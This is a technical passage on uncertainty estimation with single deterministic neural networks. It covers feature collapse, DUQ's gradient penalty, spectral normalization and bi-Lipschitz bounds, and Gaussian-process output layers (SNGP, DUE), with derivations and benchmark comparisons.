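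Whether a model should flag (1, 1000) depends on what x₂ represents. A value of 1,000 is alarming if x₂ is a medical measurement, but the network is right to ignore it if x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet. The labels don't determine which differences matter, so any remedy has to add an assumption about that. The remedy may also reduce accuracy, because the network then has to represent changes that are irrelevant to the task.

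Trained networks do collapse in this way. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained a network to separate two round clusters of points in a plane. The network mapped the whole plane onto a single line, and it mapped a point far from both clusters to the same place as the training data. A network with the constraints described below kept that point separate.

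### Deterministic uncertainty quantification

The 2020 paper's method, DUQ, replaces the softmax layer with a centroid for each class, a point that represents the class in feature space. For class k, a learned matrix W_k transforms the features f(x), and the network outputs a kernel value that falls with the distance from the centroid e_k:

κ_k = exp(−‖W_k f(x) − e_k‖² / (2nℓ²))

Here n is the number of coordinates and ℓ, the length scale, sets how quickly the kernel value falls with distance from the centroid. With ℓ = 0.1, the setting for both image experiments in the paper, an input that differs from the centroid by 0.1 in every coordinate has a kernel value of 0.61, and a difference of 0.3 gives 0.01. The model predicts the class with the largest kernel value and uses that value as the certainty score. If all the values are low, the input fits none of the classes.

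For an example with label y, the loss is a sum of separate yes-or-no cross-entropies, one per class:

L = −ln κ_y − Σ_{k≠y} ln(1 − κ_k)

The first term is the squared distance to the correct centroid divided by 2nℓ², so its pull does not fade for distant inputs. Fading gradients were one reason why researchers abandoned RBF networks in the 1990s. Unstable centroids were another. DUQ moves its centroids with running averages instead of gradient descent. After each batch, it updates the average number of examples N_k and the average sum m_k of their transformed features:

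N_k ← γN_k + (1 − γ) · (number of class-k examples in the batch)

m_k ← γm_k + (1 − γ) · (sum of their transformed features)

e_k = m_k / N_k

With γ = 0.999, a typical batch moves a centroid only 0.1% of the way to that batch's average. The loss still pushes the centroids further and further apart, so training also penalizes large weights.

None of this prevents feature collapse, and the pull towards a single point per class may encourage it. DUQ therefore adds a gradient penalty with weight w:

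w · (‖∇ₓ Σ_k κ_k‖² − 1)²

The gradient measures how quickly the sum of the kernel values changes with the input. The two-sided penalty grows when the gradient's length is above or below 1. A one-sided penalty would apply only above 1, so a constant function, which maps every input to the same output, would satisfy it.

Even the two-sided penalty constrains only one direction at each input. In the two-number example, a kernel sum with a slope of 1 along x₁ and 0 along x₂ incurs no penalty, and (1, 1000) still goes undetected. van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They call their explanation of the penalty speculative and rely on experiments to justify using it.

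The first experiment used two interlocking crescents of points. With the two-sided penalty, DUQ was certain only near the crescents. With the one-sided penalty or none, it was also certain far from the data. An ensemble was certain everywhere except along a diagonal line, because its members had all separated the crescents in almost the same way.

| Method | Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
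|---|---|---|
| Single softmax network | 84.3% | 90.6% |
| Ensemble of five | 86.1% | 93.3% |
| DUQ without the penalty | 94.8% | 86.1% |
| DUQ with the penalty | 95.5% | 92.7% |

On Fashion-MNIST, almost all of the gain came from the kernel output. The penalty added 0.7 points at its best weight, 0.05, and lowered the score at weights of 0.2 and above. On CIFAR-10, DUQ without the penalty did worse than a plain softmax network, and adding the penalty raised its score almost to the ensemble's. The paper attributes this difference to greater variation among images within a CIFAR-10 class, which makes the network more likely to merge different-looking inputs.

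For CIFAR-10, the researchers chose the penalty weight that best separated correct from incorrect predictions on held-out images, so they needed no OOD data. The penalty reduced accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%, while the ensemble reached 95.2%. It also slowed training: one pass through the data took 21 seconds for a softmax network, 27 for DUQ without the penalty and 103 with it, almost as long as the 105 seconds for five softmax networks. DUQ is much faster than the ensemble only at prediction time, when it is about four times as fast.

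### Ambiguous inputs and harder datasets

DUQ can give an ambiguous input and an unfamiliar one the same score. If inputs that look alike belong to class k with frequency q, their average loss for that class is −q ln κ_k − (1 − q) ln(1 − κ_k), which is lowest at κ_k = q. A handwritten digit that is equally often a 3 and an 8 should therefore get a kernel value of 0.5 for both classes, however many such digits the training set contains. With ℓ = 0.1, an unfamiliar image that lies 0.118 per coordinate from the centroid for 3 also gets 0.5. DUQ's score uses only the largest kernel value. The second-largest might distinguish the two cases, but not if the unfamiliar image lies equally far from two centroids.

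The 2020 DUQ paper offers no formal way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues still include DUQ in their 2026 software package, with the original CIFAR-10 settings, and treat its kernel distance as a measure of total uncertainty.

The gradient penalty caused problems on harder datasets. In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), Liu, Lin and colleagues trained DUQ on CIFAR-100 with a larger network and got 78.5% accuracy, compared with 79.8% for an ordinary network. DUQ's AUPR with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set was also slightly lower, at 73.2% versus 74.5%. The journal version, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), adds that the penalty can make deep residual networks unstable to train and seemed to limit what the network could learn on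 CIFAR-100.

*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) similarly reports that DUQ did not converge to a reasonable model on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet until the researchers replaced the gradient penalty with spectral normalization. The modified version scored 88.7% against SVHN, compared with 82.9% for an ensemble, but its results varied by about six points.

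### Bi-Lipschitz maps and spectral normalization

Later distance-aware methods mostly constrain the feature extractor itself. They aim for a bi-Lipschitz map, for which two positive constants A and B exist such that, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

A · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ B · ‖x − x′‖

The upper bound limits how much a small change in the input can change the features. The lower bound prevents feature collapse by requiring inputs that are far apart to have features that are far apart. The extractor that outputs only x₁ meets the upper bound with B = 1, but no positive A satisfies the lower bound, since (1, 0) and (1, 1000) have the same feature.

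Spectral normalization puts an upper bound on how much each layer can stretch distances between inputs. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, which can stretch a distance by at most its largest singular value, called its spectral norm. ReLU never increases distances, so bounding the spectral norm is enough to bound the layer. If the norm exceeds a chosen bound b, training multiplies W by b divided by the norm.

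Computing the norm exactly at every step would be slow, so researchers estimate it by power iteration. Starting from a random vector u, each round multiplies by the transposed matrix and then by the matrix itself, rescaling the result to length 1 each time:

v ← Wᵀu / ‖Wᵀu‖,  u ← Wv / ‖Wv‖

Repeated multiplication turns both vectors towards the direction of greatest stretch, and the estimate is uᵀWv. For example, if a matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.5, and the starting vector has equal coordinates, the estimate is 2.96 after one round and 3.00 after two. Weights change little between training steps, so the next step can start from the current u. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) reports that, with this shortcut, one round per step was enough in practice.

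Spectral normalization alone does not prevent collapse. With a bound of 0.9, it would reduce the example matrix's factors to 0.9 and 0.15, shrinking distances along the second direction even further. The lower bound comes from residual connections, which add a block's input back to its output.

### How weak the guarantee is

A residual block computes f(x) = x + g(x), where the residual branch g consists of ordinary layers. Suppose that g stretches distances by at most a factor c, with c below 1. By the triangle inequality,

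‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + c) ‖x − x′‖

The reverse triangle inequality gives the lower bound, as *Invertible Residual Networks* (2018) shows:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − c) ‖x − x′‖

The branch can cancel part of the difference between two inputs but never all of it. For L blocks in a row the factors multiply, so the whole network satisfies

(1 − c)^L ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + c)^L ‖x − x′‖

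Liu and colleagues used this result to justify spectral normalization for uncertainty estimation. The bi-Lipschitz bound is valid but very loose. With c = 0.9 and L = 10, it allows the network to shrink a distance by a factor of 10¹⁰ or stretch it by a factor of about 613.

In the worst case, a network can meet the condition and still effectively lose an input dimension. If every branch outputs (0, −0.9x₂), each block maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, 0.1x₂). After ten blocks, (1, 1000) has become (1, 0.0000001), which no practical distance score would separate from (1, 0).

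A smaller c gives a tighter guarantee. With c = 0.1, ten blocks keep every distance between 0.35 and 2.6 times its original size. But each block can then change the difference between two inputs by at most a tenth, which leaves the network little freedom to learn. If c is 1 or more, the guarantee disappears, because a branch that outputs (0, −x₂) can remove x₂ in a single block.

### Image classifiers break the conditions

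Most published methods do not use a bound below 1. In *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) report typical values between 3 and 6. Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) chose 3 because it was the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy. These bounds apply to individual layers, so a branch with two layers can have a constant as high as 9 even with a bound of 3.

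Batch normalization, which rescales the features between layers, can stretch distances further. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that in trained residual networks without spectral normalization, it multiplied some channels by up to about 12, and 95% of channels by more than 1. They extended the constraint to batch normalization layers, which Liu and colleagues had not done. The norm of a convolution is also hard to compute, and the usual approximation can underestimate it, so the true norm may exceed the chosen bound. Liu and colleagues noted that convolutional layers needed a looser bound to perform well, and asked whether some other mechanism was at work.

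A more basic obstacle is that feature extractors reduce the number of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), while a Wide ResNet, a common residual design, has 640 features. A bi-Lipschitz map is continuous and never sends two different inputs to the same point. A theorem that Brouwer proved in 1911 implies that no such map exists from an open region of a 3,072-dimensional space into a space with fewer dimensions. Smith and colleagues point out that earlier work on these methods overlooked this.

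A matrix that maps 3,072 inputs to 640 outputs has at least 2,432 independent directions in which the input can change without changing the output. The same is approximately true of a smooth nonlinear network for small changes to an image, although the directions depend on the image.

The theorem rules out a guarantee for every possible image, but a network might still preserve distances between the images it receives in practice. Photographs occupy only a small part of pixel space, and some projections into far fewer dimensions nearly preserve the distances within a finite set of points. These facts offer less reassurance for OOD detection, because unfamiliar inputs may lie outside the part of the space that training covered. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* calls strict preservation "both impossible and likely undesirable" and aims for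 approximate preservation, with the bound tuned on validation data.

Strict preservation is undesirable partly because pixel distance is a poor measure of difference in meaning. Shifting a picture of fine stripes by one stripe changes nearly every pixel but hardly changes what a person sees, while changing a few pixels can turn a 3 into an 8. Liu and colleagues wanted to preserve meaningful distances, such as how similar two sentences are. They argued that the upper bound makes the network less sensitive to meaningless noise and the lower bound keeps it sensitive to meaningful changes. But spectral normalization controls ordinary Euclidean distance, and both bounds treat all changes of the same size alike. A network that preserved this distance exactly would have to respond more strongly to the shifted stripes than to the altered digit.

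### Which image differences survive

Smith and colleagues looked for another explanation of why these constraints seem to help. They described images by their spatial frequencies, where low frequencies represent broad shapes and gradual shading, and high frequencies represent fine texture.

Convolutional networks shrink their feature maps by discarding pixels, for example by keeping every second row and column. An image of alternating black and white columns then becomes identical to a plain black or white image, while broad patterns survive. A network that halves its maps twice keeps frequencies up to a quarter of the original maximum.

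The rest of the argument concerns how a residual branch affects low frequencies. A convolution multiplies each frequency by its own factor, and batch normalization rescales a whole channel. ReLU mixes frequencies, but if the difference between two images consists mainly of low frequencies, ReLU cannot enlarge that low-frequency part. A branch with a constant below 1 therefore shrinks low-frequency differences, and the reverse triangle inequality again prevents the block from cancelling them. The theorem gives only some positive lower bound per block, so over many blocks this guarantee can become as weak as the original one.

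They checked the theorem on small Wide ResNets trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with consistent results. On Fashion-MNIST, the assumption about low frequencies held for 86% of the input images but for only 18% to 54% of the cases inside the network, while the theorem's conclusion held far more often. The table shows how often the residual branch shrank the low-frequency difference between two images, in the block where this happened least often.

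| Bound in spectral normalization | Lowest share of cases |
|---|---|
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 100% |
| 3 | 98% |
| 6 | 92% |
| 9 | 85% |
| No spectral normalization | 86% |

The results support the idea that residual networks tend to keep low-frequency differences between natural images. They are weaker evidence that spectral normalization at the usual bounds helps, since networks without it also satisfied the condition in most cases.

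Smith and colleagues also searched for collapse with an algorithm that starts from an image and takes many small random steps, adjusting each so that the distance in feature space barely changes. It found images that differed substantially from the original in pixels but had nearly the same features, even when it could change only low frequencies. Placing a low-pass filter after every residual block made the low-frequency search fail but greatly reduced accuracy. Collapse thus appears to be rare among natural images but easy for an attacker to produce.

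Direct comparisons suggest that spectral normalization helps with some output layers. Liu and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 with a Gaussian-process output layer, whose uncertainty depends on distance in feature space. Adding spectral normalization raised AUPR from 87.6% to 92.3% against SVHN and from 74.6% to 80.1% against CIFAR-10. With an ordinary output layer, it made almost no difference on either test. This fits the view that spectral normalization improves distances in feature space, although the theorem cannot explain the gains if its bounds are too loose.

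Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) report a much larger effect. For one model, AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 49.8%, no better than chance, to 95.9%. But the unconstrained version used VGG-19, which has no residual connections, and the constrained one used a Wide ResNet, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of spectral normalization.

### Keeping features informative

Another approach is to get the network to retain information about its input. An invertible network does this by design, since its input can be recomputed exactly from its features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tried one as the feature extractor for DUQ. It worked well on the two crescents, but they could not get good accuracy and uncertainty from it on larger images. Such a network cannot reduce the number of dimensions, so it needs a lot of memory. Invertibility also does not set a useful minimum distance,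 since the blocks that turn (1, 1000) into (1, 0.0000001) are invertible.

*A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) describes a network that is bi-Lipschitz by construction, with direct control over the whole network's bounds. The paper uses this network as the feature extractor in DUQ and drops the gradient penalty. Controlling the bounds directly avoids multiplying loose bounds over many blocks, but by Brouwer's theorem the network still cannot have fewer output dimensions than input dimensions.

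Reconstruction training allows fewer dimensions. It adds a second network, a decoder, that reconstructs the input from the features, and penalizes the difference between the reconstruction and the original. In the two-number example, if the extractor discards x₂, the decoder can do no better than guess its average, 0, which gives a mean squared error of 1. Keeping x₂ removes this error. However, the penalty applies only to training inputs, where x₂ is rarely above 4, so it does not determine where the network places an input with x₂ = 1,000. For images, the penalty also encourages the network to store background detail that may be irrelevant.

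Contrastive training needs no decoder. It typically makes two altered versions of each image, for instance by cropping it or changing its colours, and trains the network to give them similar features while keeping the features of different images apart. Two dogs of different breeds then get separate features, although a classifier could merge them. The network learns to ignore whatever the alterations change, so if training changes colours at random, the features may no longer reveal an unusual colour. Liu and colleagues note that data augmentation and pretraining without labels also improve uncertainty estimates, but leave open whether they do so by making networks closer to bi-Lipschitz.

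*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) criticizes both standard constraints. The gradient penalty requires a lot of computation because training has to differentiate through the input gradients, and spectral normalization depends on residual connections. The paper adds that neither explicitly preserves information specific to each example. Its method, DDAR, learns a set of prototypes along with the network and uses a "distinction maximization layer" over them to keep the features informative. DDAR works with any architecture, and the paper reports better results than earlier single-pass methods on toy problems, image classification and OOD detection in text. However, if DDAR's features have fewer dimensions than the input, it also cannot rule out collapse for every possible input, so its claim to avoid collapse depends on the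 datasets tested.

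## Gaussian-process output layers

A feature extractor that preserves distances is of little use with an ordinary softmax layer, because softmax confidence depends on how far a feature vector lies from the boundaries between classes. Confidence is high far from a boundary, even where there are no training data. Two distance-aware methods, SNGP and DUE, therefore replace the softmax layer's linear map with a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty depends on distance from the training data.

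### A distribution over functions

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The function's values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution, and a kernel sets how strongly the values at two points are correlated. SNGP uses the RBF kernel on feature vectors h:

k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖² / 2)

Nearby points have almost the same value, and distant points are almost independent. Suppose that every value has a variance of 1 before any data arrive, and that we then observe n noisy values at a single point, with a noise variance of 0.1. At distance d from that point, the remaining variance is

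1 − exp(−d²) · n / (n + 0.1)

| Distance | After 1 observation | After 100 observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.091 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.666 | 0.632 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |

More data nearly remove the uncertainty at the observed point but have almost no effect three units away. However, an exact Gaussian process has to invert a matrix with one row per training example, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of examples. It also has no exact formula for classification. SNGP and DUE approximate the Gaussian process in different ways.

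### The minimax argument

Liu and colleagues, who introduced SNGP, justify distance awareness by considering the worst case. A model can learn the label probabilities for familiar inputs, but the training data reveal nothing about the labels of unfamiliar ones. Suppose an opponent chooses those labels to make the model's loss as large as possible. With ten classes and the squared error as the loss, a uniform prediction costs 0.90 whatever the label. A prediction of 90% for one class, with the rest divided evenly, costs 1.79 if the label is another class. The uniform prediction has the lowest worst-case loss, so the best overall prediction is

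p(y | x) = P(x familiar) · p_learned(y | x) + P(x unfamiliar) · 1/K

Liu and colleagues prove this for a family of proper scoring rules that includes cross-entropy.

The proof takes the probability that x is familiar as given and does not show how to estimate it. It also assumes the worst case for the labels of unfamiliar inputs. The journal version, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, notes that this assumption is too pessimistic when, for example, a classifier trained to recognise trucks receives a picture of a pickup truck.

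The formula does not include distance either. Liu and colleagues argue that a model needs a good notion of distance to judge whether an input is familiar, but a prior network trained on outliers tries to do so without one. Liu and colleagues' formal definition of distance awareness uses the average distance to the training data, which can be misleading. If the training data form two equal clusters at −10 and 10, the point 0 has an average distance of 10, the same as the centre of each cluster, even though there is no data near it. A Gaussian process correctly has high variance at 0 and low variance at the clusters. The argument therefore supports caution on unfamiliar inputs more than it supports using distance to recognize them.

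### How SNGP works

SNGP starts with a spectral-normalized feature extractor. It passes the feature vector h through D random cosine functions:

φ(h) = √(2/D) · cos(Wh + b)

The entries of the matrix W come from a standard normal distribution and those of b from a uniform distribution between 0 and 2π. Both stay fixed during training. The dot product φ(h) · φ(h′) approximates the RBF kernel. To see why, take one random row w of the matrix and one offset b:

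2 cos(w·h + b) cos(w·h′ + b) = cos(w·(h − h′)) + cos(w·(h + h′) + 2b)

Averaging over b removes the last term, and averaging the remaining term over w gives exp(−‖h − h′‖² / 2). Liu and colleagues used 1,024 cosines for images. With that many, the typical error is about 0.03 for two points far apart, whose true kernel value is close to 0.

A linear layer computes the logit for class k as φ(h) · β_k. Gradient descent on the usual cross-entropy loss trains the weights β_k together with the feature extractor. The Gaussian process is now a linear model with D weights per class, so the size of its matrices no longer depends on the number of training examples.

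To find out how well the data determine these weights, SNGP uses the Laplace approximation, which places a normal distribution around the trained weights. Its covariance Σ is the inverse of the loss's curvature, called the precision matrix (unrelated to the Dirichlet precision S):

Σ⁻¹ = I + Σ_i p_i (1 − p_i) φ_i φ_iᵀ

The identity matrix I comes from the prior. The sum runs over the training examples, and p_i is the network's probability for the class in question. The method can compute the sum in one pass through the data during the last epoch, and then inverts the D × D matrix once.

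The factor p(1 − p) gives more weight to examples with predictions closer to 50%. It is 0.25 for a 50% prediction and 0.0099 for a 99% prediction, so a hundred identical examples reduce a variance of 1 to 0.04 in the first case and to 0.50 in the second. This is reasonable because clear examples do not determine exactly how large a large logit should be, and the probability barely depends on its exact size. However, a familiar, unambiguous input can therefore have a higher logit variance than a familiar, ambiguous one.

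At prediction time, a single pass through the network gives φ, the logits φ · β_k and the variance σ² = φᵀΣφ.

### From variance to probability

The final prediction should average the class probabilities over all plausible logits. The 2020 experiments did this by drawing ten random sets of logits, which is cheap because the feature extractor runs only once. The journal version uses a formula called the mean-field adjustment and reports similar performance:

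adjusted logit = logit / √(1 + πσ²/8)

For two classes, the formula comes from replacing the sigmoid with a normal cumulative distribution function that has the same slope at zero. The average of that function over a normal distribution has an exact formula. The table shows how the adjustment affects a logit of 3.

| σ² | Adjusted logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.953 |
| 1 | 2.54 | 0.927 |
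| 20 | 1.01 | 0.733 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.616 |

When all classes share one variance, the adjustment amounts to temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each input, so it never changes the predicted class.

The scale of the variance strongly affects confidence. If the maximum variance is 1, a completely unfamiliar input with a logit of 3 still gets a confidence of 92.7%. The journal version therefore multiplies the kernel by an amplitude chosen to minimize the loss on held-out familiar data. The amplitude affected calibration but generally had little effect on OOD detection, because it barely changes the order of the scores.

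### Reported results

Liu and colleagues compared SNGP with an ensemble of ten networks, using a Wide ResNet for images and the language model BERT for text. In the text task, CLINC, a chatbot must match a request to one of 150 services and recognize requests that fit none of them. The networks trained on 150 sentences per service. In the table, OOD detection is measured by AUPR for images and AUROC for text.

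| Measure | Single network | Ensemble of ten | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 96.0% | 96.6% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-10 calibration error | 2.3% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 78.1% | 96.4% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 83.5% | 88.8% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10 time per image | 3.9 ms | 38.1 ms | 6.3 ms |
| CLINC accuracy | 96.5% | 97.5% | 96.6% |
| CLINC calibration error | 2.4% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
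| CLINC, requests that fit no service | 89.7% | 96.4% | 96.9% |
| CLINC time per sentence | 10.4 ms | 84.5 ms | 17.4 ms |

SNGP detected unfamiliar inputs slightly better than the ensemble and was five to six times faster, but its predictions were less accurate. It was still slower than an ordinary network, taking 60% longer per image and 67% longer per sentence.

The image results depend partly on how Liu and colleagues measured uncertainty. They used K / (K + Σ_k exp(logit_k)), which is the vacuity of an evidential network whose evidence is the exponentiated logits. This score depends on the size of the logits, which should be small far from the data in a Gaussian process. It may work poorly for an ordinary network, because adding the same constant to every logit changes the score but not the cross-entropy loss. In the journal version, they repeated the image tests using the largest class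 probability as the score and AUROC as the metric.

| Training set | OOD set | Single network | Ensemble of ten | GP layer only | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.6% | 94.7% | 96.4% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.3% | 91.4% | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 79.9% | 81.2% | 83.5% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 79.5% | 81.4% | 79.7% | 79.8% |

SNGP still did better than the ensemble on house numbers, which look very different from the training photographs, but the ensemble did better on more similar images. The Gaussian-process layer without spectral normalization did about as well as full SNGP. This weakens the case for spectral normalization from the 2020 ablation, where it made a clear difference on CIFAR-100.

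On text, adding spectral normalization to the Gaussian-process layer raised AUROC from 94.1% to 96.9%. Liu and colleagues normalized only the layer that summarizes the sentence, because they found that BERT's pretraining already preserved distances well enough. The journal version added a test on DNA sequences, with ten types of bacteria for training and 60 others as OOD inputs. SNGP's AUROC was 67.2%, the ensemble's 67.1% and the single network's 64.0%, so none of them detected unknown bacteria reliably.

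### Shrinking variance where there are no data

The cosine approximation has a weakness that an exact Gaussian process does not: with enough data, a model with a finite number of cosines can become certain of its predictions even in regions without data. Each cosine extends over the whole feature space, so data in one region help determine its weight everywhere, and the model can become certain of all its weights.

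Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with a one-dimensional regression problem that had no training data between −3 and 3. SNGP's uncertainty in this gap was high with 1,000 training points, but with a million it was about as low as in the regions with data.

The journal version of SNGP reports a more favourable result on a similar problem, where the cosine approximation closely followed an exact Gaussian process apart from some periodic ripples. In a Gaussian process with inducing points, the approximation that DUE uses, the mean in regions without data depended on where those points lay and did not return to zero. The SNGP finding is compatible with the less favourable result, because the fault in SNGP appears only when the dataset is large relative to the number of cosines. With more cosines, the fault appears only at larger dataset sizes, but the computation needed for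 the variance grows with the square of the number of cosines.

### DUE and inducing points

DUE, the method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, summarizes the training set with a small number of inducing points. These are artificial points in feature space, each with a normal distribution over the function's value there. Training learns their positions along with the means and covariances of their values. With a single inducing point at distance d, whose value has a learned variance c, the variance of the prediction is

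1 − exp(−d²) · (1 − c)

Even if c falls to zero, the variance three units away is still 0.9999, so uncertainty cannot vanish far from the inducing points.

The training objective is the sum of the expected log-likelihoods of all the examples minus the KL divergence between the learned distribution of the inducing values and their prior. Unlike an evidential penalty, the KL term is counted only once for the whole dataset, so more data near an inducing point reduce the variance of its value. In the earlier example with a noise variance of 0.1, the best c is 0.1 / (n + 0.1), the same as for an exact Gaussian process.

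Deep kernel learning, which puts a Gaussian process on learned features, had produced poor uncertainty estimates before DUE. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trace this to the training objective. Once the model fits the data, training minimizes the remaining term, the log determinant of a matrix built from the kernel values between training points. For two points with kernel value k and a noise variance of 0.1, the determinant is 1.21 − k². It falls from 1.21 when the points are far apart to 0.40 when k = 0.9, so moving their features together lowers the objective. DUE counters this with residual connections and spectral normalization, which it also applies to the batch normalization layers.

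Earlier versions of deep kernel learning needed a separate pretraining phase. DUE places the inducing points at the centres of clusters of initial features, then trains from scratch with the usual Wide ResNet settings. Ten inducing points were enough for CIFAR-10, and adding more did not significantly change accuracy or log-likelihood. The table shows AUROC against SVHN, where every method except DUQ uses the entropy of the prediction as the score.

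| Method | Training time | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single softmax network | 1× | 96.2% | 93.2% |
| DUQ | 3.5× | 94.9% | 94.0% |
| SNGP | 1× | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| DUE | 1× | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| Ensemble of five | 5× | 96.6% | 96.7% |

DUE came close to the ensemble at OOD detection but was one point less accurate. SNGP's lead over the plain network was no larger than the standard errors of 0.6 and 0.8 points, which is a much weaker result than in the SNGP papers.

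### Deciding whom to treat

DUE also handles regression, which DUQ's loss does not allow. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested it on the Infant Health and Development Program dataset, which has about 750 records. The task is to predict how much a treatment would change each person's outcome. The model predicts the outcome with and without treatment and takes the difference. A Gaussian process gives the joint distribution of the two outcomes, so one pass also gives the variance of their difference. This variance should be high for people unlike anyone who received the treatment, or unlike anyone who did not.

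The researchers then referred some cases to an expert and measured the error on the rest, using random referral as a control. The table shows the root mean squared error over 1,000 runs for DUE and for an ensemble of five TARNet networks, a common design for this task.

| Dataset | Cases referred | Method | Random referral | Referral by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10% | Ensemble | 1.14 | 0.76 |
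| Standard | 10% | DUE | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| With a shift in the population | 50% | Ensemble | 1.74 | 1.19 |
| With a shift in the population | 50% | DUE | 1.63 | 1.05 |

DUE was already more accurate than the ensemble under random referral, so part of its advantage comes from better predictions. Its uncertainty was also more useful for choosing which cases to refer on the standard dataset, where it reduced the error by 47%, compared with 33% for the ensemble. Under the population shift, the reductions were similar, at 36% for DUE and 32% for the ensemble.

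### Choosing between SNGP and DUE

SNGP fixes its cosines in advance and computes the covariance from a formula, so it changes ordinary training very little. DUE learns its inducing points and their covariance, which keeps its variance high in regions without training data. DUE's approach added about 4% to the time per epoch on CIFAR-10. But DUE uses a separate Gaussian process for each class, and according to the journal version of SNGP, methods of this kind require too much computation for tasks with very many classes, such as ImageNet, on which that paper tested SNGP. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that DUE's uncertainty estimates have no guarantee, because the layers that shrink the image are not bi-Lipschitz.

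### What the variance measures

In both methods, the variance can shrink as relevant data accumulate, which the precision S in evidential learning does not do at its optimum. For SNGP this requires the precision matrix to be a sum over the training set. The settings of Liu and colleagues (2020) used a running average over batches instead:

Σ⁻¹ ← 0.999 · Σ⁻¹ + 0.001 · (contribution of the current batch)

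If it runs long enough, this average settles at the contribution of a typical batch, however many batches the dataset contains, so the variance no longer reflects the amount of data. Liu and colleagues describe the exact sum as an alternative, and the journal version makes it the standard procedure.

The more basic limitation is that both methods treat the features as known. The variance measures uncertainty about the output layer, given one trained feature extractor. Under feature collapse the variance is low, and the calculation does not account for the possibility that another extractor would have kept the inputs apart. Ensemble members have different extractors, so their disagreement captures some of this uncertainty.

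The journal version of the SNGP paper recommends ensembles of SNGP models when enough compute is available. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and other distortions, calibration error was 9.9% for one SNGP model, 9.2% for an ordinary ensemble and 4.2% for an ensemble of ten SNGP models. The SNGP ensemble needs ten forward passes per input instead of one.

The usual scores also mix the two kinds of uncertainty. A familiar but ambiguous input with a logit of 0.5 and no variance has a probability of 62.2%. An unfamiliar input with a logit of 3 and a variance of 100 has a probability of 61.6%. Neither the probability nor the predictive entropy can be used to tell these cases apart. The journal version presents this mixing as a possible advantage, since being close to the decision boundary and being far from the data are both reasons for doubt.

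To get the epistemic uncertainty, a user can read the variance directly, or draw many sets of logits and apply the entropy decomposition. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that single-pass methods with a closed-form prediction offer only their built-in uncertainty measure unless one samples from them.

### Bayesian output layers without a kernel

Later methods often keep the ordinary linear output layer and place a distribution over its weights. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, Kristiadi and colleagues showed in 2020 that this corrects the overconfidence of ReLU networks far from the data. The correction follows from the mean-field formula. When features grow in proportion to a factor t, the logit and its standard deviation do too. If these are 3t and 2t, the adjusted logit levels off at 2.39 and the confidence at 91.6%, instead of approaching 100%. A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel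 reduces overconfidence further because its logit returns to zero far from the data.

Last-layer Laplace, which Daxberger and colleagues made practical in 2021, fits a distribution over the last layer's weights after the network is trained. Variational Bayesian last layers (VBLL), introduced by Harrison and colleagues in 2024, learn this distribution during training, as DUE learns the distribution over its inducing values.

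*Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression*, the 2026 paper from Google whose quantile method outperformed evidential regression on video and ride data, extends VBLL to targets with several likely values. For each of a set of quantiles, the output layer has normally distributed weights, so its prediction is normal too, with a standard deviation s that depends on the features. Quantile regression normally minimizes the pinball loss, which for the quantile κ charges κ per unit when the target is above the prediction and 1 − κ per unit when it is below. The paper derives the expected loss exactly. If δ is the target minus the mean prediction, it is

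δ · [κ − 1 + N(δ/s)] + s · n(δ/s)

N and n are the cumulative distribution and density of a standard normal variable. When the mean prediction is exactly right, the expected loss is 0.40s, so reducing s lowers the loss on each example. A KL term, counted once per dataset, keeps s close to its prior value where examples are scarce. Training needs no random sampling, and with 64 features, computing the variance adds negligible computation.

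A second version divides the target's range into bins and classifies inputs into them, using the same mean-field adjustment as SNGP. It suits targets with sharp, separate peaks, while the quantile version suits smooth or heavy-tailed ones.

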